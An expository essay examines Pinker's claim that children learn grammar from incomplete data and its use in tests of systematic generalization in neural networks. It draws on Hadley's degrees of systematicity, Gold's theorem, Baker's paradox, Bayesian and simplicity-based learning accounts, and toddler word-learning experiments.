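# Learning grammar from incomplete data: Pinker's argument as a reason to test machines on unseen combinations

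## The argument, its origin and its terms

In its first years, a child hears only a small part of what its language allows, yet it soon understands and produces sentences that nobody has ever spoken to it. Linguists and psychologists have long argued about how this is possible. Researchers working on artificial neural networks also use this fact as a standard for tests. They reason that since people learn a grammar from incomplete data, a network that supposedly generalizes as people do should be able to cope with incomplete data too. For the fact itself, they cite a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker.

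In *Learnability and Cognition*, Pinker (1989) asks how children learn that "give them a book" is good English and "donate them a book" is not, even though they form sentences they have never heard and adults rarely correct their grammar. He takes it as a premise that the child's data are incomplete, and mainly examines how learners avoid extending a pattern to unheard sentences that are ungrammatical.

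### Words and positions

Suppose that a learner of English has heard four sentences: "The girl chased the dog", "The dog saw the girl", "The dog sat near the girl" and "The girl saw the otter near the heron". Sorted by noun and by position, they give this grid:

| | Subject | Object | After "near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| girl | heard | heard | heard |
| dog | heard | heard | not heard |
| otter | not heard | heard | not heard |
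| heron | not heard | not heard | heard |

English allows all twelve combinations. The learner has heard seven of them and has no example of the other five.

"The girl saw the dog" is a new sentence for this learner, but an easy one, because the learner has seen both nouns in those positions before. "The otter chased the girl" is harder, because the learner has never seen "otter" as a subject. Both require systematic generalization, the correct handling of familiar parts in new combinations. A learner shows weak systematicity if it succeeds on new sentences after training on data that include every word in every position it can take. It shows strong systematicity if it succeeds on new sentences that put a word in a position where that word never appeared in training.

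An experimenter who builds the training data can leave a cell empty on purpose. The empty cell is then a withheld combination, one that the grammar allows but the learner does not see in training. The incompleteness requirement is that a test withhold a significant fraction of all the allowed combinations, not just one or two.

In real languages, some cells are empty because the combination is ungrammatical. In a table with verbs as rows and sentence patterns as columns, "give" fits both "give a book to them" and "give them a book", but for most speakers "donate" fits only "donate a book to them". A child who has never heard "donate them a book" is in the same position as the learner who has never heard "otter" as a subject, because neither has heard the combination. Yet using "otter" as a subject is correct, while saying "donate them a book" is an overgeneralization, the extension of a pattern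 to a case the language does not allow. Pinker's problem concerns gaps of the "donate" sort, but tests of systematic generalization normally score a network only on gaps of the "otter" sort, so they reward a learner for filling every gap it meets.

### The argument, step by step

In print the argument takes up a single clause. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Learners hear only a small part of what the grammar of their language allows.
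2. They nevertheless come to know the rest.
3. So people generalize across large gaps in their data.
4. Anyone who claims that a system matches human systematicity should judge the system by that same ability.
5. So a test of the claim must withhold a large fraction of the allowed combinations.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims about children, and recordings and experiments can provide evidence for or against them. Step 4 is a principle about fair comparison, so it applies only to people who make the comparison. An engineer who wants a working translation system and makes no claims about how humans learn can consistently ignore it.

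The phrase "a small part" in step 1 could mean a small part of the sentences or a small part of the grid of nouns and positions, and the difference matters for every later step. The four nouns above and the pattern "The A chased the B near the C" yield 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sentences, including odd ones in which a noun repeats. Suppose the learner hears only four of them, with the nouns in these orders: girl, dog, otter; dog, otter, heron; otter, heron, girl; heron, girl, dog. Every noun has then appeared once in every position, so the grid has no gaps, even though the learner has missed 60 of the 64 sentences, about 94 percent of the language.

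So a child's data can be drastically incomplete as a sample of sentences but complete, or nearly so, as a sample of combinations of word and position. Step 1 is trivially true of sentences, because a natural language allows an unlimited number of them. But step 5 is about combinations, so the argument needs step 1 to be true of combinations too. That is a separate claim, and only a record of what children actually hear could support it.

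The argument is also loose in two smaller ways. None of the steps contains a number, so the meaning of "large" in step 5 depends on how big the gaps in step 3 turn out to be. And "the rest" in step 2 includes knowing which sentences are not allowed. A child who has learned adult English knows that the "donate" cell must stay empty, so a learner that filled in every blank would not have learned what step 2 describes.

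### From "John loves Mary" to three degrees of systematicity

The debate goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units whose connections change strength with training. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they argued that cognitive capacities come in symmetrical groups, so that whoever can think one thought can also think others with related content. Their standard example, as restated in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025), is that practically anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as evidence that thoughts are built from parts, with rules that act on their structure, and held that connectionist networks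 as such had no structure of that kind.

This claim relates one ability to another in a mind that already has both. It doesn't specify a training set, and it leaves open how much either ability owes to experience. A test of a network needs to specify the training data, because a network that has seen both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" will handle both even if it has no systematicity.

In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992), Robert Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, proposed grading learners by how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences, and distinguished three degrees.

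A learner shows *weak systematicity* if it can process new sentences with a familiar structure after training on data that contain every word in every position it may take. Vegner and colleagues give the example of a system that has trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" and can process "Mary loves John".

*Quasi-systematicity.* The learner can also process new sentences that contain another sentence, but only if each word in the inner sentence has already appeared in the same position in some simple sentence. Hadley's example is "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom". A quasi-systematic learner can process this sentence only after seeing "Tom" as the object of a simple sentence, such as "Jane saw Tom".

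A learner shows *strong systematicity* if it can handle new sentences, simple or embedded, in which a word appears in a position it never occupied in training. Hadley's example is a child at the zoo whose mother tells her to look at the otter. The child asks what an otter is, and the mother points and says that this is one. Soon afterwards the child says that this otter is chasing the other one, using the word as a subject although she has never heard it used that way.

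A network's place on the scale depends on the difficulty of its test as well as on its ability. Hadley called networks "at least" weakly systematic if they had been tested only on easy sentences, since nobody knew how they would have done on harder ones. Such easy tests were common. St. John and McClelland built a network that assigned meanings to simple English sentences. They generated all 2,000 sentences of a toy language with ten nouns and ten verbs, trained the network on 1,750 of them, and found that it interpreted 97 percent of the remaining 250 correctly. Hadley pointed out that any given noun fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For the training data to lack that combination, all 200 would have had to be among the 250 test sentences, which is next to impossible if the experimenters chose them at random. The test sentences were new, but they almost certainly contained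 no new combination of word and position, which makes the experiment an example of the ambiguity in step 1.

Hadley thought it clear that people reach the strongest degree. He argued that children learn many names through "what's that" games shortly before they begin to put words together, and understand the new words in sentences within minutes. He added that young children combine words in orders they cannot have copied from adults, and that adults who pick up a word in conversation can use it at once in any position. He did not draw on Pinker to make this case. The three definitions do not specify how many combinations must be missing from the training data, so one word in one new position would satisfy their wording.

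The omission matters because the zoo story does not fully support the incompleteness requirement. In the grid, "otter" is a nearly empty row, but many other rows are full. The child has heard plenty of other nouns as both subjects and objects, so she can treat the new one the same way. A test that keeps most nouns out of some position removes much of that evidence. Even if everything Hadley wrote about otters is right, it is unclear how well a child would do if she had heard most nouns in as few positions as "otter".

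Vegner and colleagues stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about mental representations, whereas Hadley's degrees describe behaviour after training. They call this change an operationalization, meaning that a measurable stand-in replaces something nobody can observe, and they warn that success on the stand-in is at best evidence for what it replaces. As a caution, they cite a case from animal psychology in which researchers used a matching task to find out whether animals grasp the relation "same or different", until others showed that certain animals solved it by reacting to how varied the items in a set were. Withholding combinations is one way to prevent such short cuts, so experimenters have a reason to do it whatever the truth about children.

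### How "a significant fraction" entered the definition

The condition on quantity came two years after the three degrees. In 1994 Hadley published two articles in the journal *Mind and Language*. The first examined six networks and concluded that probably none of them had strong systematicity. The second was a reply to Christiansen and Chater and to Niklasson and van Gelder, who had proposed networks of their own. According to *Syntactic Systematicity Arising from Semantic Predictions in a Hebbian-Competitive Network* (Hadley, Arnold and Cardei, 1998), Hadley first offered the definition that refers to a significant fraction in this reply.

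Hadley and Hayward (1995), in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, also credit the reply, and they state the condition as a rule that the training data must keep each word in "a significant fraction of the training vocabulary" out of some of its positions. The 1998 paper turns this rule into a requirement that the learner carry a significant fraction of its vocabulary over to new positions. The two versions fit together, since a learner can show this ability only if the data leave out some of the positions.

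The 1998 paper also gives a motive. It objects that the networks of the early 1990s generalized only in very limited contexts and only for a small fraction of their words. Christiansen and Chater's claim, for instance, covered a single construction, nouns joined by a conjunction. If a network generalizes for two nouns out of fifty, its success may be partly due to something about those two nouns. Requiring it to generalize for a large share of the vocabulary rules that out. This is a good reason for the requirement, but it concerns networks and would hold even if children heard every word in every position.

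Neither conference paper lists Pinker in its references. The longer journal article on the same network, *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Hebbian Connectionist Learning* (Hadley and Hayward, 1997), lists three of his works, including the 1989 book. Hadley and Hayward therefore knew of the book by then, but listing it is weak evidence that they based the fraction on it.

Wold, Charpentier and Simon make the link explicit in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025). Building on Hadley's 1994 work, they define strong systematicity by three requirements. The system must (i) be weakly systematic and (ii) process new sentences in which a familiar word appears in a position it never occupied in training. For example, a system that has never met "Mathilde" as a subject must process "Mathilde knows Sigurd and Sigurd knows Olav". Requirement (iii) is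 that the training data omit a significant fraction of the possible combinations of parts and positions. They justify this requirement by stating that "humans learn grammars based on largely incomplete data", citing Pinker (1989). This justification is the five-step argument. It may come from Hadley's 1994 reply, or Wold and colleagues may have added it to an older rule; the conference papers from Hadley's group do not settle which.

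The unit of counting also changed between 1995 and 2025. Hadley and Hayward count words, while Wold and colleagues count combinations. In the 1995 experiment, eight of the twelve nouns, or two thirds, appeared only as subject or only as object. Twelve nouns in two positions make 24 combinations, and the training data lacked eight of those, or one third. With two positions, the data could never lack more than half the combinations, because every word has to appear in at least one position. The same experiment therefore looks severe or moderate depending on what one counts, and neither count establishes how much missing data is enough.

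Wold and colleagues use a looser standard than the one they define. Their experiments vary how evenly words fill a position, using an artificial language of commands with few positions for each part of speech. They judge Hadley's original condition too restrictive for such a language, given how many examples neural networks need. So they let a test word appear in training in the same role within an embedded sentence, as long as that embedded sentence was in a different place in the larger sentence.

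The citation is broadly fair. Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003) also cite the book, among several works, for the view that what children hear greatly underdetermines the grammar they arrive at, and they note that critics dispute this view. But the premise occupies little of the book. In the table of contents of the new edition of *Learnability and Cognition* (2013), "The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition" starts on page 5, and by page 8 the text has moved on to Baker's paradox, the puzzle of how children learn which verbs are exceptions to a pattern when nobody tells them.

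## What learning theory says about partial samples

Pinker's 1989 book discusses incomplete data under the heading "The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition". The problem, which is older than the book, is how a learner can get from a finite sample of sentences to the right grammar when infinitely many grammars fit any such sample. *Formal models of language learning* (Pinker, 1979) gives the example of a learner who has heard only "the dog barks". The language could consist of all three-word strings, all article-noun-verb sequences, or that one sentence alone, or it could be English. Further sentences rule out some candidates but always leave infinitely many, so no procedure can get every language right from a finite sample. Learning theorists therefore asked only whether a learner could eventually get it right.

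### Gold's theorem

In 1967 the mathematician E. Mark Gold made this question precise enough to settle by proof. In his setup, somebody picks a target language from a family the learner knows in advance. The learner then receives an endless sequence of sentences and, after each one, guesses a language from the family. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. The learner cannot know when it has reached that point, because a later sentence might always force a new guess.

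Gold compared two kinds of data. A *text* contains only grammatical sentences, in any order and with any repetition, and includes every sentence of the language at least once. An *informant* also supplies ungrammatical strings, labeled as such, which give the learner negative evidence. A learner masters a family of languages if it can identify every language in it, whatever order the data come in.

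A simple family of languages illustrates the difficulty. Its sentences are "It is old", "It is very old", "It is very very old" and so on. Language 0 contains only the first sentence, Language 1 the first two, and so on for every number. The Unlimited Language allows any number of "very"s. Each numbered language is finite and contained in the next, and the Unlimited Language contains them all.

A cautious learner always guesses the smallest language that contains everything it has heard. This works for every numbered language, but if the target is the Unlimited Language, longer sentences keep arriving and the learner never stops changing its guess. A bold learner jumps to the Unlimited Language at some point, say after hearing five "very"s in a row. If the target is Language 7, that guess is wrong. But every sentence of Language 7 also belongs to the Unlimited Language, so no sentence will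 ever contradict the guess, a point Gold made in a line that Pinker quotes.

Cleverer strategies fail too. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, proves this by building, for any learner whatever, a text that defeats it:

1. Give the learner the sentence of Language 0 until it settles on Language 0.
2. Then give it the sentences of Language 1, over and over, until it settles on Language 1. What it heard earlier also belongs to Language 1, so the sequence is still a legitimate sample.
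3. Go on in the same way to Language 2, Language 3 and the rest.

If the learner never settles on the language presented at some stage, the presentation stays at that stage forever, and the learner receives a complete text for that language without identifying it. If the learner settles at every stage, it changes its guess infinitely often and so never identifies the Unlimited Language, even though the whole sequence is a complete text for it.

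An informant removes the difficulty, because the learner can start with the Unlimited Language and drop it as soon as the informant rejects a string. Changing the family of languages also removes the difficulty. The cautious learner learns every remaining language if the Unlimited Language is taken out. If the family instead contains only the Unlimited Language and Languages 0 to 10, the learner can guess the smallest language that fits and switch permanently to the Unlimited Language at the eleventh "very".

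Pinker reviewed this work in 1979 for developmental psychologists, who at the time seldom cited it. He argued that children are like a learner with a text, because adults rarely correct their grammar, children take little notice when they do, and Brown and Hanlon had found no difference in how parents responded to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Since children nevertheless learn, some part of Gold's setup must not fit them, and Pinker considered four possibilities. The order of the sentences could carry information. Success could mean getting close to the target grammar rather than matching it exactly. Sentences could arrive with stable probabilities, and James Horning had shown in 1969 that a learner can then converge on a correct grammar if it starts with a prior probability for each one. Or the child could consider only some of the possible languages. Pinker noted that this last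 possibility commits the theorist to at least a weak form of nativism, the view that part of the knowledge is inborn, and somebody still has to specify what the child considers. None of the four makes learning quick. A learner that checks grammars one by one would face more than 10^100 candidates just among the finite-state grammars (a very simple type) with seven words and seven internal states.

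### A gap that never closes

In a text, every allowed sentence eventually appears. Tests of systematic generalization withhold some combinations however long training lasts, so the theorem does not describe these tests.

Suppose that a language has sixteen combinations of word and position and that the experimenter withholds one. In Gold's terms, an endless run of such data is a text for a different, smaller language, in which the sixteenth combination is ungrammatical. If the family of languages to be learned includes that smaller language, a learner that meets Gold's criterion for the family must eventually treat the withheld combination as ungrammatical, and so fail the experimenter's test. A learner can meet the criterion and pass the test only if the family excludes the smaller language.

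Many writers have read more into the theorem than it contains, and Johnson lists several. Terrence Deacon attributed the result to the intricacy of natural grammars, but the proof doesn't depend on how intricate any one language is. A family containing only one language is learnable, however complicated that language is, because the learner can always guess it. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff set the result aside because Gold's learner had no biases, though the proof covers every learner, biased or not. The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that children predict what they will hear and treat failed predictions as evidence, but the theorem covers learners of that kind too.

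Johnson's own criticism is more damaging. Gold's criterion requires success on every text, even bizarre ones, and sets no deadline. By contrast, almost any normal child in almost any normal surroundings learns something close enough to the community's language within a few years. If Gold's setup had a deadline, no learner could be sure of telling apart even two overlapping languages, because the text may start with any number of sentences that belong to both. A learner choosing between Language 1 and Language 2 could hear a billion sentences before the first "very very". Real children do not meet such texts. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which limits every calculator but never affects ordinary sums. Johnson also lists page 10 of Pinker's 1989 book among the passages that wrongly use Gold's model to draw conclusions about the need for negative evidence.

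This criticism does not apply to the book's discussion of verbs. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney took the logical problem to stem from Gold's theorems. Scholz (2004), in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, replied that MacWhinney's solutions cannot be judged until the problem is stated exactly. Johnson's analysis distinguishes the logical problem from Gold's theorem. A learner that treats the absence of a form as evidence against it can avoid the logical problem, but the theorem still applies.

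### Baker's paradox

The linguist C. L. Baker described the puzzle in 1979, and Pinker built his 1989 book around it. The puzzle arises from three assumptions about patterns such as the dative alternation, which is the choice between "give the book to her" and "give her the book".

- *The pattern is productive.* Speakers extend it to verbs they have never heard in it.
- *The exceptions are arbitrary.* Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, give the example of "confess". People confess the truth to Doug but do not "confess Doug the truth", although the near-synonym "tell" allows both orders.
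- *There is no negative evidence.* Nobody tells the child which verbs are exceptions.

Together, these assumptions imply that a child who has learned the pattern will apply it to "confess" and never find out that this is wrong. But adults know it is wrong, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

If we drop the first, we get a conservative child who uses each verb only as others have used it. Such a child has no exceptions to unlearn, but real children are not this conservative. Pinker (2004), in *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition*, a reply to MacWhinney, cites errors such as "Button me the rest" and "Don't giggle me", and points out that adults readily accepted "fax him the instructions" when fax machines were new. A wholly conservative learner would also produce none of the withheld combinations and score zero on a test of strong systematicity.

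If the exceptions are not arbitrary, a child could tell from a verb's meaning or sound whether it is an exception, which is roughly Pinker's own solution. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott accept that meaning helps but doubt that it is enough. "Kick" allows the double-object order and "carry" does not, even though carrying a thing is at least as likely as kicking it to put it in someone's possession. A network trained on meaningless symbols normally can't use this solution, because the only evidence that a symbol is an exception is where it occurs.

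The third assumption is the most relevant to the tests. Even if nobody corrects the child, the child may notice that an expression never occurs and infer that it is ungrammatical, which is called indirect negative evidence. This would explain how speakers come to reject "confess Doug the truth", but it would also lead the child to reject "otter" as a subject if "otter" never appeared as one. Pinker raised this difficulty in a 2004 reply, using the past tenses "goed" and "wugged". Children hear neither, yet they readily form "wugged" from the invented verb "wug". Absence therefore explains nothing unless the theory specifies which absences the child keeps track of. In the same reply, Pinker restated the whole problem as one of uneven generalization: children extend what they know along some dimensions but not others, and a theory has to specify which.

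### What one empty cell is worth

Probability theory can measure how strongly a combination's absence suggests that the language forbids it. In the example of sixteen combinations, one never occurs. Suppose each training sentence contains one combination, drawn evenly from those the language allows. Each observed sentence then has probability 1/16 if the language allows all sixteen, and 1/15 if it allows only fifteen. Both hypotheses fit the data, but the narrower one gives every observed sentence a slightly higher probability, and the advantage multiplies with each sentence. After 100 sentences, the ratio is (16/15)^100, or about 635 to 1 in favour of the narrower hypothesis.

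We can count these odds in bits, where each bit doubles them. Each sentence adds log₂(16/15), or about 0.093 bits, so 100 sentences add 9.3. A learner that still fills the gap after 100 sentences must have started with a bias of more than 9.3 bits towards the complete pattern. To fill it after 1,000 sentences, the learner would have needed a starting bias of about 93 bits. For this learner, more training of the same kind makes the withheld combination seem less likely.

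The incompleteness requirement raises the price steeply. If the experimenter withholds several of the sixteen combinations, and the learner compares "all sixteen allowed" with "only the ones that occurred", the figures are these:

| Combinations withheld | Evidence per sentence | Evidence after 100 sentences | Odds against the full pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 bits | 9.3 bits | 635 to 1 |
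| 4 | 0.415 bits | 41.5 bits | about 3 trillion to 1 |
| 8 | 1 bit | 100 bits | about 10^30 to 1 |

These numbers follow from the size principle, which Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths formulated. If a hypothesis allows |H| equally likely kinds of observation, n independent observations that fit it have probability 1/|H|^n. In *Learning the unlearnable*, Regier and Gahl (2004) used the principle against the claim by Lidz and colleagues that infants could not have learned how "one" works in "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", where it stands for "red ball". No example would contradict a child who thought it stood for "ball", since every red ball is a ball. But if the child were right, "one" would sometimes refer to a blue ball, and it never does. Regier and Gahl gave a learner four equally probable hypotheses, only one of them right, in a world with balls of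 two colours. Five examples raise the probability of the right hypothesis from 25 to about 91 percent. Regier and Gahl name page 6 of Pinker's 1989 book among the places that overlook this kind of inference.

Under its stated assumptions of perfect memory and a very short list of hypotheses, the demonstration answers the claim that such knowledge must be innate. But it poses a problem for tests of systematic generalization. The learner can do without correction because it prefers narrow hypotheses, and when a combination is withheld, the narrow hypothesis rules that combination out, which the test counts as an error.

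Hadley's child at the zoo easily uses "otter" as a subject partly because she has hardly heard the word. Suppose that she has heard it three times, never as a subject, and that nouns in general occur equally often in four positions. The chance of missing the subject position three times is (3/4)^3, or 42 percent, so the absence is only about 1.2 bits of evidence against using the word as a subject, and a weak bias toward generalizing outweighs it. The 635-to-1 learner has a hundred sentences, drawn evenly, so the absence is much stronger evidence. A new word and a frequent word that never appears in one position are therefore quite different tests, although both count as tests of strong systematicity.

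The rest of the answer must lie in the learner's bias. Pinker insists that every learner has one, whatever its designer thinks about innateness. A neural network's bias, for example, lies in the features that define its units and in how the units connect. MacWhinney had cited Horning's probabilistic learner as undercutting the logical problem. Pinker thinks it strengthens the problem, because Horning had to give the learner a probability for every grammar in advance.

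### The price of an exception

One natural source of such a bias is a preference for simple grammars. Pinker dismissed this idea in 1979 because a grammar that allows every string of words is very short and no text ever contradicts it, so a learner that looks for the simplest grammar consistent with the data may never choose another. His objection holds if only the grammar's length counts. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, describe a learner that adds two lengths, the number of bits needed to state the grammar and the number needed to encode the sentences using it. A sentence with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode. The grammar that allows everything takes few bits to state, but it spreads its probability over so many strings that each real sentence takes many bits to encode.

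In the sixteen-cell example, encoding a sentence takes 4 bits if all combinations are allowed and 3.907 bits if only fifteen are. Excluding one combination therefore saves 0.093 bits per sentence, but the grammar needs extra bits to state the exception. Identifying one cell out of sixteen takes 4 bits, and saying that there is an exception takes more. If the total is 20 bits, the exception shortens the total description only after 215 sentences. Until then, the best grammar is the shorter one without the exception, which allows the missing combination. Hsu and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why children overgeneralize at first and later stop, even though nobody corrects them.

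So the score of such a learner depends on when training stops. It passes the test after 100 sentences and fails after 300, with no change in its method. The difference between the two results reflects the amount of training data, not a difference in systematicity.

A general theorem shows that, over an endless corpus, the ideal simplicity learner gives ungrammatical continuations a finite total probability, and the ceiling on that total is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the process that produces the sentences. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2010) adds that if sentences come independently from one computable probability distribution, a computable learner will almost surely settle on exactly that distribution. Gold made no such assumption about the data, which accounts for much of the difference between his negative result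 and this positive one. But if that distribution never produces the withheld combination, the learner will give the combination probability zero and again fail the test, even though it has learned the distribution exactly.

These theorems do not settle whether such learning could happen within a childhood, because *learnability* in them means learnability with as much data and computation as it takes. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, objects to an earlier result by Chater and Vitányi on three grounds: it narrows the range of data the learner must handle, it relies on steps that no computer can carry out, and it does not establish that learning is feasible. The restriction on data seems mild, since it requires only that some computable process generate the speech. The 2010 theorem answers the second objection with a computable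 method. The third objection still stands, and Hsu and colleagues themselves list the number of sentences needed as an open question.

Hsu and Chater estimated how long an ideal learner would need to learn 17 particular constructions, including the dative restrictions on "donate", "whisper", "shout", "suggest", "create" and "pour". They compared how much each restriction lengthens the grammar with how much it shortens the encoding of each occurrence, using frequencies from a corpus of 385 million words. The estimates ranged from a few years or less to longer than a human life. These absolute figures depend on the assumed size of the child's starting grammar, and fall by about half if it has 200 symbols instead of 100,000. The ranking of the constructions is more stable. In a study of 200 English speakers, Hsu and colleagues report that speakers distinguished the good form from the bad more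 sharply for restrictions that were more learnable by this measure (a correlation of 0.67 over 15 constructions).

A learner can also acquire part of its bias from the rest of the grid. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott explain the idea with bags of marbles. If someone has opened many bags and found each to be all black or all white, they will expect a new bag to be all black after drawing one black marble from it. Their model treats verbs as bags and constructions as colours. It learns both which constructions each verb takes and how strongly verbs in general tend to appear in only one construction. If most verbs appear in both constructions, the model extends a new verb from one to the other, but if each verb appears in only one, it leaves the new verb's other cell empty.

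If nouns in positions work the same way, a test that keeps most nouns out of some position removes the evidence that helped the child at the zoo and also teaches the learner that nouns are restricted to certain positions. The learner then has a reason not to generalize to the missing combinations.

Other kinds of sentences can also provide evidence about a construction the learner has rarely or never heard. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, compared whole grammars on a body of speech to children. They considered questions such as "Is the boy who is smiling happy?", where the child has to move the second "is" in "The boy who is smiling is happy" to the front, not the first. Examples of such questions may be rare or absent, but many other sentences favour a grammar with nested phrases, and that grammar helps to settle the rare case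 as well. They found that an ideal learner able to represent such grammars would come to prefer them without innate knowledge that language has this form. A test that supplies only a small grid gives the learner no comparable evidence.

### When an absence is informative

All the calculations so far assume that the learner knows how often to expect the missing form. In *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, Zhao (2026) considers a learner that does not know this. Suppose the learner never hears "She explained him the story". The grammar may not permit it, opportunities to say such a thing may be rare, or speakers may prefer "She explained the story to him". Zhao calls these three factors permission, opportunity and choice of form. If the grammar permits the expression, the probability of hearing it on any occasion is the probability of an opportunity times the probability that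 the speaker then chooses this form. From a count of occurrences, the learner can estimate only the product. If opportunities arise on 35 percent of occasions and speakers choose the form in 60 percent of them, the product is 21 percent, the same as with opportunities on 70 percent of occasions and a choice rate of 30 percent.

If the learner knows that a permitted form would occur at rate θ, then *n* absences in a row have probability (1 − θ)^*n*, and the evidence against permission grows in proportion to *n*. If the rate is unknown but constant within a setting, a long silence suggests a low rate, each further absence becomes less surprising, and the evidence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If the settings also share an unknown average, more absences in the same setting add evidence more slowly still, as the logarithm of a logarithm. Spreading the absences over separate settings counteracts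 this, because one low local rate can no longer explain them all. Zhao computed how probable sixteen absences would be if the form were permitted, with an average rate of 0.20 in every case:

| What the learner knows about the rate | All in one setting | Four settings | Sixteen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Unknown, separate for each setting | 0.234 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
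| Unknown, with a shared unknown average | 0.379 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

Lower numbers mean stronger evidence against the form.

The 635-to-1 odds assume the learner knows that a permitted combination would appear once in sixteen sentences on average. Zhao's formula gives much lower odds if the learner has only a vague expectation with the same average (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 15) and the training data are treated as one setting. The odds are then about 7.7 to 1 (2.9 bits) after 100 sentences and 68 to 1 (about 6 bits instead of 93) after 1,000. A modest bias toward accepting the withheld combination can therefore outweigh its absence for a long time. How strongly a learner should reject the combination depends on what it believes about how the experimenter chose the sentences, which a list of training examples does not show.

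A learner may also have positive grounds for filling a gap. Zhao generated thirty artificial grammars in which some nouns never stood next to a determiner (a word such as "the"), and scored each unseen pair by whether the same material tended to come after both words. After 120 sentences, a randomly chosen compatible pair outscored a randomly chosen incompatible one 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Shuffling the later material lowered this to 51 percent. The score measures only the support for a pair, not how often the pair has failed to appear.

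Seeing comparable forms in use can make a learner less sure that a missing form is permitted, because the learner expects more use and so finds the absence more surprising. In one of Zhao's calculations, the learner begins 80 percent sure that a form is permitted, checks twelve other occasions to see how common such forms are, and then finds the form itself absent sixteen times across four settings. Its confidence falls to 69.5 percent if none of the twelve checks found a comparable form in use, to 26.5 percent if three did, and to 4 percent if six did.

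Repeated absence can even reverse the learner's ranking of two forms. Zhao compares a form that the learner thinks is 90 percent likely to be permitted, and expects on 30 percent of occasions, with one that it thinks is 60 percent likely to be permitted, and expects on only 4 percent. After six absences of each, the learner finds the second more credible. These results follow from the model under chosen parameter values, and Zhao has yet to run an experiment that varies the number of settings while holding exposure constant. If people do reason this way, an experimenter who withholds a combination of common words is withholding the kind of form whose absence people would notice soonest, even when the rest of the grammar supports it.

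## Experiments that teach people new words

An experimenter can test whether people fill gaps in what they have heard by inventing a word and controlling every sentence in which a learner hears it. A learner who then uses the word in a position where they have never heard it must have generalized. Hadley's child, who hears "otter" at the zoo and soon makes it the subject of a sentence, would be an ideal case, but the story is only an illustration. There is no record of what the child had heard before and no count of how many children do the same.

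### Nouns

The study closest to a controlled version of the zoo story is *Twenty-three-month-old children have a grammatical category of noun* (Tomasello and Olguin, 1993). Tomasello and Olguin taught four invented nouns to eight children between 20 and 26 months old, in a game that ran over several weeks, and noted how the children used the nouns in spontaneous speech. Seven of the eight used the nouns in semantic roles (the parts things play in an event, such as doing the action or undergoing it) in which they had never heard them. Five of the eight also formed plurals of the new nouns.

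The sample was small, with only eight children, and the counts may well understate what they could do. The speech was spontaneous, so a child who never used a new noun in some role may just not have needed to.

Small words such as "a" may help toddlers tell whether a new noun names a kind of thing or an individual. In 1974 Katz, Baker and Macnamara introduced toddlers to a doll with either "This is a ZAV" or "This is ZAV". A second doll with different hair lay beside it. Children who understand the difference should apply "a ZAV" to either doll but "ZAV" only to the first. According to *Young Children's Use of Syntactic Cues to Learn Proper Names* (Hall, Lee and Belanger, 2001), girls as young as 17 months chose the labeled doll more often when they had heard the proper name. Boys showed no such difference even at 28 months.

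The dolls had different hair, so a girl who took "ZAV" to mean "blonde" would also have chosen the same doll. Hall and colleagues therefore used pairs of identical toys and moved the labeled toy to a new place before asking for it. Their 20-month-olds chose it alone about as often after a proper name (32 percent of trials) as after a common noun (30 percent). By 24 months, both girls and boys chose it more often after a proper name. It is therefore safer to conclude that children have this ability by their second birthday than by 17 months.

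A two-year-old can use the presence or absence of "a" to tell which class a new word belongs to, and the class determines which positions the word can take. But the children in these experiments only had to choose a toy and never had to put the word in a new position. The experiments therefore suggest how Tomasello and Olguin's children might have done that, but they aren't a second example of children doing it.

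These results support strong systematicity in Hadley's original sense, but they fall far short of the incompleteness requirement. Like the child at the zoo, the children in Tomasello and Olguin's study could draw on all the other nouns in their language. Nobody has raised, or could raise, children on a language in which most nouns appear in only one position.

### Verbs

Olguin and Tomasello (1993) reported the opposite result for verbs in a companion study published the same year, *Twenty-five-month-old children do not have a grammatical category of verb*. They taught eight invented verbs to children aged 22 to 25 months, again in a game over several weeks, and controlled which participants in the event the children heard mentioned with each verb. Children almost always marked a participant correctly if they had heard it mentioned with that verb, but otherwise did no better than chance.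 In English, marking a participant correctly mostly means putting it on the right side of the verb. The children also showed no sign of giving the verbs new endings.

Tomasello explained this with the "Verb Island" hypothesis, which holds that children first learn a separate pattern for each verb and link the patterns only later. In *The item-based nature of children's early syntactic development*, he argued more generally that young children build the vast majority of their early language around particular words and phrases. He accepted that a phrase such as "allgone sticky", which no adult would have said to the child, is convincing evidence of some abstract knowledge, but he thought such phrases were only occasional.

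A more demanding test uses word orders that English does not have. Nameera Akhtar taught two-, three- and four-year-olds three invented verbs, one in the normal English order, one at the end of the sentence and one at the beginning. The younger children used the non-English orders about as often as they corrected them. A child with a firm general rule that the verb goes in the middle should have corrected them nearly every time.

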